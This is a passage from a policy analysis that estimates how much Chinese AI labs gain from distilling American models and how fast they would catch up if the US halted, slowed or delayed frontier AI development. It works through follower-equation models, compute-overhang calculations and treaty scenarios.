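| Distilled model, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold saving would be worth more than 21 months by the formula, which would put Chinese labs well ahead of American ones. They aren't ahead, so MATH is a poor guide to general ability. Any estimate that starts from these experiments still depends heavily on the choice of test.

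The experiments also differ from what Chinese labs do with American models. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it could use all of R1's reasoning, and the models it trained were small. A lab trying to match the best American models is training a much larger model and sees less of their reasoning. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other tasks.

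The 13-month figure is another weakness. It shrinks to about seven months if effective compute has been growing faster since 2024, which would leave nothing for distillation to explain. If the true lead is nine months once unreleased American models are included, Chinese labs have made up four months rather than 6.5, from all sources together.

In April 2026, Epoch AI made its own estimate of how much compute distillation saves, using evidence beyond R1. The American model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one of the techniques behind this, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI concludes, with little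 confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold but probably not tenfold. If "several" means three to six, the formula gives five to eight months. This supports IFP's figure, though both estimates use the R1 evidence.

Other published figures are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk concludes China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. It gets the second figure by adding IFP's 6.5 months to Epoch AI's measured gap of 7, so the match with IFP's 13 months does not confirm IFP's estimate. ChinaTalk suspects the true figure is somewhat larger, because IFP counts distillation but no other channel. Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft thinks the gap, which Hindustan Times puts at 3 to 6 months, could almost double without distillation. But his think tank is affiliated with IFP,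 according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* suggested that the American lead could be 12 to 24 months if the government closed the loopholes in chip export controls and stopped distillation. This is weak evidence about distillation alone, because the estimate combines both measures and Anthropic wants both. Four to eight months seems a fair range for what Chinese labs gain from American models, if the 13-month starting point is about right.

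### How much copying the labs have found

The best evidence on the scale of distillation comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and focused on agentic coding. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, mainly targeting software engineering and long tasks.

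These are large amounts of training data. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used in its R1 experiments. At the same length, Alibaba's messages would total about 1.5 trillion tokens.

But the number of messages doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation helps most in the middle stages of training, when a model first learns patterns of reasoning from good examples. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that some Chinese labs collected too few samples to have had a substantial effect, and probably used them for small experiments. He calls the actual impact "very mixed" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's strongest labs, together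 made only about three million of the exchanges in the February disclosure.

Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes referred to itself as Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A model can start doing this after training on Claude's answers, but this doesn't show how much ability it gained from them.

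The two governments disagree about whether any of this is wrong. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the controversy as an American attempt to shape the rules of competition in America's favour. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. That is a reason for more caution about its conclusions than about its counts of messages on its own service.

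Since then, the American labs have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect distillation attempts. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse to answer. It says the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99% and may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. At OpenAI, testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%.

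Anthropic expects distillers to adapt. As Toner describes, labs also can't shut them out completely without making their products harder for everyone else to use. Hiding the reasoning gives the least protection in coding, since a paying customer has to receive the finished code. Even a large cut in the data distillers collect can leave them with a lot. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million messages would be about 15 million, nearly as many as all three labs collected in the February case. A hundredth would be about 15 billion tokens, still more than DeepSeek used to distil R1, although each message is less useful without the reasoning.

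It is too early to see the effect in the models. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, from three to six, if the measures hold back Chinese labs. But the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a wider gap would not show which of the two had worked.

Successful countermeasures lengthen the lead before a halt begins, but they also leave Chinese labs with less American help to lose, so the halt itself slows them down less. An estimate that starts from the longer lead should not also assume that the halt will take away the full 6.5 months.

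### Chinese labs' own research

Many people who follow Chinese AI think the focus on distillation is overdone. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a very good start in reasoning, but calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress and rejects the idea that Chinese labs would slow down substantially without it. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that distillation campaigns do not fully explain China's progress and pointed to real innovations that Chinese labs have published. Morningstar reports that Florian Brand, a research engineer at the American company Prime Intellect, considers the concerns largely overblown.

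Much of this research makes models cheaper to train and run. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed, so long documents take up less memory. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, so developers don't have to train a second model to evaluate them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has its own memory-saving design.

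American labs also benefit from Chinese labs' work. *America First*, an essay otherwise sympathetic to the idea that China depends on the United States, says that several Chinese techniques have become central to American models. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling (Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*). This was legal because Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to use.

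Not all Chinese labs distil American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to blaming the whole country when Anthropic had, at that point, accused three labs. ByteDance, one of the largest Chinese AI developers, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason is fear of the White House. Another is the view of its founder, Zhang Yiming, who reportedly said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*). If ByteDance's models keep pace with those of Chinese labs that distil and have similar compute, distillation is probably worth less than IFP thinks.

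Some people go further and argue that chip shortages make Chinese labs more inventive. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3* cites Mooncake, a software system that Moonshot built because it did not have enough chips. On this view, better research makes up for much of the missing compute, and China would lose little from a halt in the United States.

Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute innovate faster. AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with ten times as much can test more ideas. Some ideas only help in large training runs. The richer labs can also hire the best people. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. The most important advances of recent years also came from Google and OpenAI, including reasoning models and the Transformer, the design behind nearly all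 current language models.

Epoch AI argues that copying innovations doesn't close the gap either, because leaders can copy followers too. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept advancing. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy the results.

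This is a good reply to the claim that Chinese labs will overtake American ones through better research, but it is less reassuring if only the United States halts. Chinese labs would then not need to innovate faster than American ones, because any progress of their own would narrow the gap. American labs would also lose some of their advantages, since extra chips don't help researchers who aren't allowed to run experiments.

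### What a halt takes away

When the leader stops, the follower gets no new models to learn from but can still use those already on the market. If Chinese labs are seven months behind at that point, they still have about seven months of released American progress to distil and imitate. Distillation alone will not make their models better than the ones they copy.

How much Chinese labs can still learn from American models during a halt depends on its terms. If the halt forbids new training but lets American companies release models they have already finished, Chinese labs get perhaps two more months of progress to learn from. If those models stay unreleased, Chinese labs could get them only by stealing them.

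Cutting off Chinese access on the first day of the halt would not remove all of the benefit either. Chinese labs would keep the answers they had already collected, and CNAS notes that the gains pass from one Chinese developer to others, which saves each of them compute. Datasets and training environments that American labs bought shortly before the halt would also keep reaching the second-hand market for some months.

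Chinese labs need chips to use all this. Epoch AI points out that to reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, which copying a better model's answers does not replace. A lab short of compute may therefore take longer to absorb the last released American models than it took to follow earlier ones, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing new models for it to copy every few months.

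## If the leader stops or slows alone, how soon is it caught?

The usual rule is that a leader can pause for as long as its lead without being overtaken. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described it in 2023: if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years away, the West should pause for just under two years. Amodei applied the same rule to slowdowns in September 2026, arguing that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

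Under the rule, catch-up time equals the lead, but the AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year.

The figure of a year is a judgement, because catch-up time can't be measured in advance. As scaling01 points out, it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's compute and talent and about how much new AI speeds up research. But we can work out how much the follower must depend on the leader for the estimate to hold.

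### Why the follower slows down

Gan splits the follower's progress into two parts. Its own research adds a certain amount of capability each month, called *a*. Diffusion closes a certain share of the capability gap each month, called *d*. If the gap is *G*, then

*follower's speed = a + d × G*

Once the leader stops, diffusion shrinks along with the gap, until the follower is relying almost entirely on its own research.

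The table shows how the gap closes for a follower that starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. The gap is 100 when the leader stops, and diffusion closes 13% of what remains each month.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
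| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

After six months, the follower still has 31% of the gap to close and is moving at less than half its original speed. By the usual rule, it should have caught up by then.

The general formula uses the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, *u = d × G / a*. If *a* and *d* stay constant, the gap reaches zero after

*catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d*

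Suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both countries were then moving at a speed of *a + d × G*, so the lead was *G / (a + d × G)* months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

*catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u*

With almost no diffusion, this ratio is close to 1 and the usual rule is right. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on diffusion. If a six-month lead takes 12 months to close, the ratio is 2 and *u* must be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's speed when the leader stops.

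Gan repeats the calculation for leads of four and eight months. The last column shows how long the follower would take to close the gap through its own research alone.

| Lead | Catch-up time | *u* | Share of speed from diffusion | Own research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% | 29 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

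The closer the follower is, the weaker its own research appears, because the catch-up time is 12 months in every row. A follower only four months behind would have to be extremely dependent on the leader to need a whole year. It is hard to believe that Chinese labs owe 94% of their speed to the United States when they have published so much useful research of their own. If the lead is really four months, the catch-up time is probably well under a year. With diffusion at 80%, catch-up takes twice as long as the lead, so it takes eight months for a four-month lead and 16 months for an eight-month lead.

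The 80% is what you have to believe about Chinese labs if you accept both the lead and the 12 months. Since those two numbers both come from the AI Futures Project, the 80% is no evidence that the 12-month estimate is right.

### Is 80% believable?

IFP estimates that distillation alone recovers half of the American compute lead, or 6.5 months out of 13. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 80%, which is a share of the follower's speed at one moment. The 80% also covers every kind of diffusion, including the gossip and job changes through which Epoch AI thinks ideas spread from richer labs to poorer ones.

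The two methods also disagree about how fast Chinese labs would improve on their own. IFP's calculation assumes that without distillation they would be about 13 months behind but would still improve as fast as American labs, because their compute would grow and their algorithms would improve at the same rate. In Gan's equation, a follower that lost all diffusion would drop to a fifth of its speed and fall further behind every month.

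IFP's version gives a rough estimate that Chinese labs could catch up without any help in about 13 months if American labs stopped. Help from American models already on the market would shorten this, though not below the 6.5 months by which Chinese labs now trail. A year is near the top of this range.

The follower in Gan's full model also looks too weak for the compute that Chinese labs have. The model starts when AI has fully automated coding, and research in it speeds up as compute grows and AI improves. It gives a catch-up time of 12 months only if the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability. The model assumes that research speed scales with the square root of compute, so this follower would have 1.7% of the leader's compute.

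Published estimates of the disadvantage are much smaller. IFP estimates a ratio of 16 to 1 between the top labs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage in compute at 9 to 1. Gan tried several stronger followers, each six months behind the leader, and the second column below converts their research speeds into compute.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Leader's compute advantage at that speed | Catch-up time |
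|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 58 times | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 14 times | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 6 times | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 2 times | 6.0 months |

A 16-fold advantage therefore gives a catch-up time of a little over nine months, and a ninefold advantage gives about eight and a half. Chinese labs may get less out of each chip than American labs do, which would move the catch-up time back toward a year. But if China pooled its chips in one national project, as the AI Futures Project once imagined, the advantage of the leading American company could fall to about two. The catch-up time would then be no longer than the lead, so the usual rule would hold.

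If the leader halts alone with a lead of about six months, rivals would probably catch up in nine months to a year. A government that planned to halt for the full year would risk restarting after they had caught up.

The United States could lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research or by reducing diffusion. If a six-month lead takes 12 months to close, a 10% cut in either the follower's research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

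New chip rules and the campaign against distillation now put pressure on both parts. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing all of this compute would cut research speed by about a quarter, which would give the leader only about another month and a half before it is caught. The real effect would be smaller, because smuggled chips already in China would keep running.

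### After the restart

The AI Futures Project argues that a lone pause is a limited risk because the United States can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. The follower equation supports this for short pauses. If the leader stops for six months, its lead falls from six months to just under two. When it returns to its old speed, the follower has less to copy than before the pause, so it falls behind again. A year after the restart, the lead is back to about five months.

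A short halt therefore takes away most of the leader's lead in the first months after the restart. This loss matters a great deal if the dangerous capability is only a few months away then, and much less if it is years away.

Parrack argues that the main American advantage is a nine-to-one lead in compute, not a few months of research, and that this advantage becomes more valuable as AI improves. More compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and can put more AI workers into the economy or the military. A country that pauses its research but keeps its chips still has this advantage when it restarts. Parrack also considers the risks that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, or that export controls might fail.

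A long halt is much riskier. In Gan's calculation, the leader waits 36 months while the follower advances. The follower passes the leader's level after a year but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts with three years of accumulated compute and still reaches TED-AI first, at month 39.6.

This reassuring result depends on the follower having very little compute. By the same equations, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute gets there first, at about month 38. A follower with a ninth gets there at month 34, before the leader restarts.

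### Slowing down without stopping

Under Gan's overtaking rule, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Diffusion helps the follower only while it is behind, because once it draws level there is nothing left to copy. To pass the leader, the follower would need to be faster on its own research alone.

If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at

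*long-run gap = (v − a) / d*

If *v* is less than *a*, this number is negative and the follower eventually overtakes the leader. In the example with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's full speed, so the leader could slow down by almost 80% without losing first place, but it would lose most of its safety margin.

| Leader's speed | Long-run gap (100 at full speed) | Catch-up time if the leader then stops |
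|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 12 months |
| Half | 37 | 7 months |
| A quarter | 6 | under 2 months |
| A tenth | follower overtakes after 16 months | – |

Governments can't directly set the speed of AI progress, so most proposals limit something that companies use in research. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. This leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, although the group expects the safety research to help capabilities about as much as another 5% would. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the limit into a full pause.

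In Gan's model, labs normally spend half of their compute on capability research. If the leader cuts that share tenfold, to 5%, it stays ahead, but at the closest point the follower is only 4.5 months from catching up. The smallest share that keeps the lead indefinitely is 0.86%. If the leader spends 0.5% on capability research and 25% on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

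The 0.86% is low and the 12 months is long because both assume a very weak follower. Under the overtaking rule, the leader must spend at least as much compute on capability research as the follower does. If both normally spend half of their compute on it, a leader with 16 times as much compute as the follower must spend about 3% of its compute on capability research. A leader with nine times as much must spend 5.6%, slightly more than the AI Futures Project's proposal leaves.

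ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead under limits of this kind, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than you might expect. By the formula that converts compute into months, a lab would lose about three months if it gave up half of its compute and six and a half if it gave up three quarters. But a tenfold cut would take away almost 11 of the 13 months of lead that compute alone should give American labs. The argument is strong for moderate limits but shaky for one as strict as 5%.

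The timing of a slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. One of its proposals would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Compared with limits on compute, this would allow faster progress at first and slower progress once models are very capable. Another proposal would cap each company's estimated risk per month.

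Gan finds that both policies can backfire if China keeps racing, because they slow the leader just when the follower can draw close at a high level of capability. At the closest point, the follower is 3.9 months from catching up under the rule on older models and 1.5 months under the cap on risk, compared with 9.9 months in a full-speed race. The chance that either country causes a catastrophe rises from 80% in the race to 87% under the rule on older models and 97% under the cap.

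These percentages come from a scenario in which full-speed development is already very dangerous and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Different assumptions would change them a lot. The timing problem is more general. A slowdown planned as if the leader were alone can use up the leader's margin in the months when the leader needs it most.

### Holding back finished models

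Governments could also leave research alone but make companies wait longer before releasing a model, to allow more time for testing. In ChinaTalk's view, US regulation is heading this way. Such a rule delays the public's access to a dangerous capability, but it isn't pacing, because the companies' internal models improve as fast as before.

Delaying releases should reduce the real American lead little, if at all. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. If following American labs gives them about six months of progress, and American companies hold each model for six extra months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models on each side may then hardly change, and ChinaTalk suggests it might even widen.

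The follower equation shows how this could happen if diffusion comes only from released models. Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and no delay between training and release, then start holding back every new model for six months. During the first six months, they release nothing new, and Chinese labs close 69% of the gap to the newest public American model. Public tests would show Chinese labs less than two months behind, but the unreleased American models would have advanced by six months, so the real lead would have grown to almost eight months. Once releases resume, Chinese labs settle back to six months behind the public models and 12 months behind the unreleased ones.

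The gain is smaller if some diffusion doesn't depend on release, because hiring, gossip and theft can spread methods from models that nobody outside the company has used. If half of all diffusion worked this way, the lead in the example would settle at nine months instead of 12. Theft could wipe out the gain. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, and a long wait before release gives spies more time to steal a model's weights while it is still ahead of everything on the market.

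Public opinion might not follow the real lead either. For the first six months, every published comparison would show China closing in, and the best evidence against this would be inside American companies. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer, and Qian argues that perceived threats shape this judgement more than test results do. A release delay could therefore lose political support for seeming to give the lead away, even if it protected the lead.

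ChinaTalk expects a delay to reduce American labs' revenue but doubts that all of the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors. Even so, the labs would have less money for chips, which could reduce the lead later.

### A ceiling for both countries

A common ceiling at the leader's present level at first shrinks the lead as much as a halt by the leader alone, because the follower keeps advancing at *a + d × G* until it reaches the ceiling. In the 12-month example, a three-month ceiling cuts a six-month lead to three and a half months, and a six-month ceiling cuts it to just under two. After a year the lead is gone, even if nobody cheats.

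The treaty makes a difference only once the follower reaches the ceiling. A follower that has signed must stop there, so the old leader no longer risks falling behind by waiting. If the inspections work, the old leader can stay stopped for years, which it could not safely do alone. When the ceiling lifts, the two countries start from the same capability, and the one with more compute should pull ahead again.

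Publishing AI research would bring the two countries level sooner. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all of it under an international agreement, partly because open research is easier to verify. Publishing would raise *d* in Gan's equation, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If *d* doubled in the 12-month example, the follower would reach the ceiling in about eight months. The group considers publishing less attractive if the United States acts alone, unless Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

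The United States could keep more of its lead by negotiating a ceiling above its present level that rises over time. As long as the leader stays at the ceiling, it advances as fast as the ceiling rises, and the overtaking rule applies. Some of the gap remains if the ceiling rises faster than the follower could advance through its own research. If it rises more slowly, the follower eventually reaches the ceiling too, and the two countries then advance together.

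## How does cancelled compute spending change the delay and the lead?

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whether or not companies are allowed to use it for research. A real halt could leave that growth unchanged, slow it or end it, depending on what the rules forbid.

A government can stop companies from using chips for frontier research, buying more chips, or building more chip factories. Only the ban on research is essential to a halt, and by itself it may cancel little spending. If companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes for a full pause, they keep earning money and still have a reason to buy chips.

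Some purchases would probably disappear anyway. In Gan's scenario, a lab normally uses 45% of its compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. If all of it goes to customers, they immediately get 2.2 times as much compute. That increase equals about seven months of growth at the usual rate, so a company could skip half a year of purchases and still meet demand. Investors may also have paid for some of the planned chips because they expected better models, and a halt would temporarily remove that reason.

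The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could impose a customers-only rule on its own companies with little setup, but that two rival countries would struggle to verify one quickly. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a time. Companies earn nothing from chips that are switched off, so a hurried treaty could cancel far more spending than a well-prepared one.

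AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the world's AI compute would grow from 10 million H100 equivalents that March to 100 million by December 2027. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the extra 90 million would cost about $2.8 trillion. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, so the chips should cost less than that, but buildings and power would add to the total. Companies order chips and lease data centres well before they need them, so some of this compute would arrive even if they stopped ordering on the first day of a halt.

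### How much time the restart makes up

Gan's progress law says how fast capability rises:

*speed of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5*

Better models make research more productive because they help to build their successors. Gan assumes that research productivity rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. With a research elasticity of 0.5, research capacity doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six, so it grows at a monthly rate of g = ln 2 / 12, about 0.058.

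At full speed, the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months. With the compute that companies had at the start, and no more, it would take

*(e^(18g) − 1) / g = 31.7 months*

This is the total amount of research that lies between the two milestones, and a halt doesn't change it.

Suppose a halt begins at the Automated Coder and lasts a year, while companies keep buying chips. They miss research that would have taken 17.3 months with their original compute. Without the halt, they would have finished by month 18. By then, their research capacity is 2.8 times the original and still growing, so they can make up the missed research in only 5.2 more months. The net delay is therefore 5.2 months.

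For a halt of D months, let k be the growth of research capacity during the halt as a share of its normal rate. It is 1 if purchases continue as planned and 0 if they stop. If growth returns to normal at the restart, then

*remaining time = (1/g) × ln[1 + (e^(18g) − 1) × e^(−kgD)]*

*net delay = D + remaining time − 18*

The table shows the net delay in months. Its figures are calculated from Gan's law, and only the remaining times for 12 and 24 months of continued buying (11.24 and 6.52 months) also appear in Gan's paper.

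| Length of halt | Purchases continue | Growth at half the normal rate | Deliveries end after a year | Purchases stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.2 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 24 months | 12.5 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 24 |
| 36 months | 21.6 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 36 |

If chips already on order keep arriving for a year, a ban on new orders adds nothing to the delay from a one-year halt but nearly five months to the delay from a two-year halt.

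A 36-month halt delays TED-AI by at least 18 months, however many chips companies have at the restart, because the overhang can save at most the 18 months that the work would have taken.

The same law implies that a ban on new chips would cause a long delay even if research never stopped. Companies that start at the Automated Coder with a fixed stock of chips need 31.7 months to reach TED-AI, a delay of 13.7 months. That is longer than the delay from a two-year halt on research during which they keep buying chips.

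Closing factories could delay TED-AI by more than the length of the halt. In the last column of the table, compute starts growing again at its normal rate on the day of the restart, but factories that sat idle or were never built can't supply that growth so quickly. If compute stayed flat for a year after the restart, the remaining work would take 25 months, and a two-year halt would delay TED-AI by 31 months.

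### How far away the capability is

The delay also depends on which capability a government worries about. The next table shows the net delay, assuming purchases continue, for capabilities that would otherwise have arrived at different times after the halt began.

| Capability would have arrived after | Net delay from a 12-month halt | Net delay from a 24-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.6 months | 21.8 months |
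| 6 months | 9.3 months | 19.7 months |
| 12 months | 7.0 months | 15.9 months |
| 18 months | 5.2 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 2.0 months | 5.5 months |

A halt delays a dangerous capability by almost the halt's full length if it starts just before companies would reach that capability, but by very little if it starts three years before. Companies would have done only a seventh of the necessary research in the first of those three years, because they have far more chips later. Governments that halt early but let companies keep buying chips therefore mostly delay the capabilities that come next, which may not be the ones they fear.

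These figures probably overstate the overhang for short halts. Under Gan's law, extra chips speed up research from the first day, but a long training run takes months however much hardware is available. However, the AI Futures Project expects companies to use a halt to prepare training data for later, and human engineers to keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Both would make the restart faster than these figures suggest.

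Companies might also give customers more chips during a halt and find it hard to take them back. If research gets a quarter of the compute after the restart instead of half, the net delay from a 12-month halt rises from 5.2 to 8.4 months.

A regulator could deliberately make the delay as long as the halt by limiting the share of compute that labs use for capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that after a one-year halt, a lab can follow its original schedule exactly one year late with an eighth of its compute, because its total compute has quadrupled. If the rules limit research to that share, and to a smaller share after a longer halt (about 3% after two years), every capability arrives late by the full length of the halt. Companies can use their other chips for customers or safety research, so nobody has to cancel an order. But the limit has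 to stay in force after the halt ends, and if the treaty collapses, nothing prevents companies from using those chips for capabilities research.

### How strongly progress depends on compute

Gan assumes the research elasticity of 0.5 without estimating it. A 2026 calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, suggests that compute may matter more than that value implies. It compares two companies at the same milestone, one that keeps its research compute fixed at its present level and one that loses 90% of its research compute, with equal cuts to experiments, automated researchers and training runs.

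Capability in this calculation depends on all the training a company has done, with each unit of compute weighted by how good the software was when the company used it. Right after the cut, the second company adds new training at a tenth of its previous rate, so its progress also falls to a tenth. Progress then partly recovers because the software keeps improving, which makes each new unit of compute count for more. The software improves more slowly than before, though, because the company can run fewer experiments.

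Over the whole period, the company with a tenth of the compute takes about six times as long as the other, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the slowdown is about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The second most important input, how much software progress depends on compute for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

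Under Gan's square-root law, a tenfold cut would slow progress by a factor of only 3.2, just outside that interval. A sixfold slowdown implies an elasticity of about 0.78. At that elasticity, companies would make up more time after a halt than the first table shows, if extra chips speed up research as much as lost chips slow it down. That assumption is doubtful because the returns to extra compute usually diminish, so a tenfold increase may well speed up research less than a tenfold cut would slow it down.

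The rate at which compute grows is just as uncertain. Gan's scenario has compute doubling every six months, which is about how often Gan says the compute used in training runs has doubled since the early 2010s. But during a halt companies accumulate chips, not training runs, and AI 2027 projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's scenario.

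| Assumption, with purchases continuing | 12-month halt | 24-month halt | 36-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 5.2 | 12.5 | 21.6 |
| Research elasticity of 0.78 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Compute grows 2.25-fold a year | 7.1 | 15.4 | 24.6 |

A two-year halt causes a net delay of about 10 to 15 months under all three assumptions. Chip purchases make a larger difference, since the delay is 24 months if companies stop buying.

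### What shared cancellation does to the lead

If both countries cancel their purchases, the ratio between their compute stays where it was when the halt began. Suppose American labs have 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs at that point, which should give them a 13-month lead by the earlier conversion. Compared with both countries carrying out their plans, cancelling leaves the Americans with a smaller lead if the ratio would have risen above 16 by the end of the halt, and a larger one if it would have fallen below 16.

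| Ratio if purchases had continued | Lead that ratio would have given | Effect of cancelling on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.9 months | 1.9 months lost |
| 16 | 13 months | none |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 2.2 months saved |

Small differences in growth can produce these ratios. Suppose American compute would have quadrupled in each year of a two-year halt. The ratio would have reached 24 if Chinese compute had grown 3.3-fold a year, and fallen to 10 if it had grown 5.1-fold.

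The first of these cases looks more likely, because the new American limits on renting chips abroad push the ratio towards 24. China would need to import a great many chips to narrow the ratio, since it makes so few of its own. Shared cancellation would therefore probably shorten the American lead by a month or two. The loss would be nearer one month if Chinese labs can always close half of the gap by distilling American models.

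The leader loses much more time if it alone cancels compute spending. If it stops buying for a year while the follower's compute quadruples, the ratio of their compute falls from 16 to 4 and the leader loses 6.5 months. This could happen even under a treaty that binds both countries, if the treaty stops only research and lets each side decide how much compute to buy. American investors might lose interest in data centres for models that nobody is allowed to improve, while the Chinese government kept paying for its own.

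A treaty can also change the ratio by letting the follower buy more compute. Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would do this because both countries continue to build data centres during its halt. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, gives figures in its critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The United States has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8%, and by 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%. The ratio falls from 10 to 1.75, which by the same conversion would shorten the US lead by about eight months. That is four times the loss when both sides cancel spending and the ratio would otherwise have reached 24.

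Forethought separately worries that Plan A would also let China catch up on algorithms, because companies would have to publish their research. If the deal then broke down, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is today.

### What happens if someone destroys the chips

Countries could also lose compute through sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They compare it to nuclear deterrence. Whether the threat would deter anyone depends partly on how long an attack would delay the victim.

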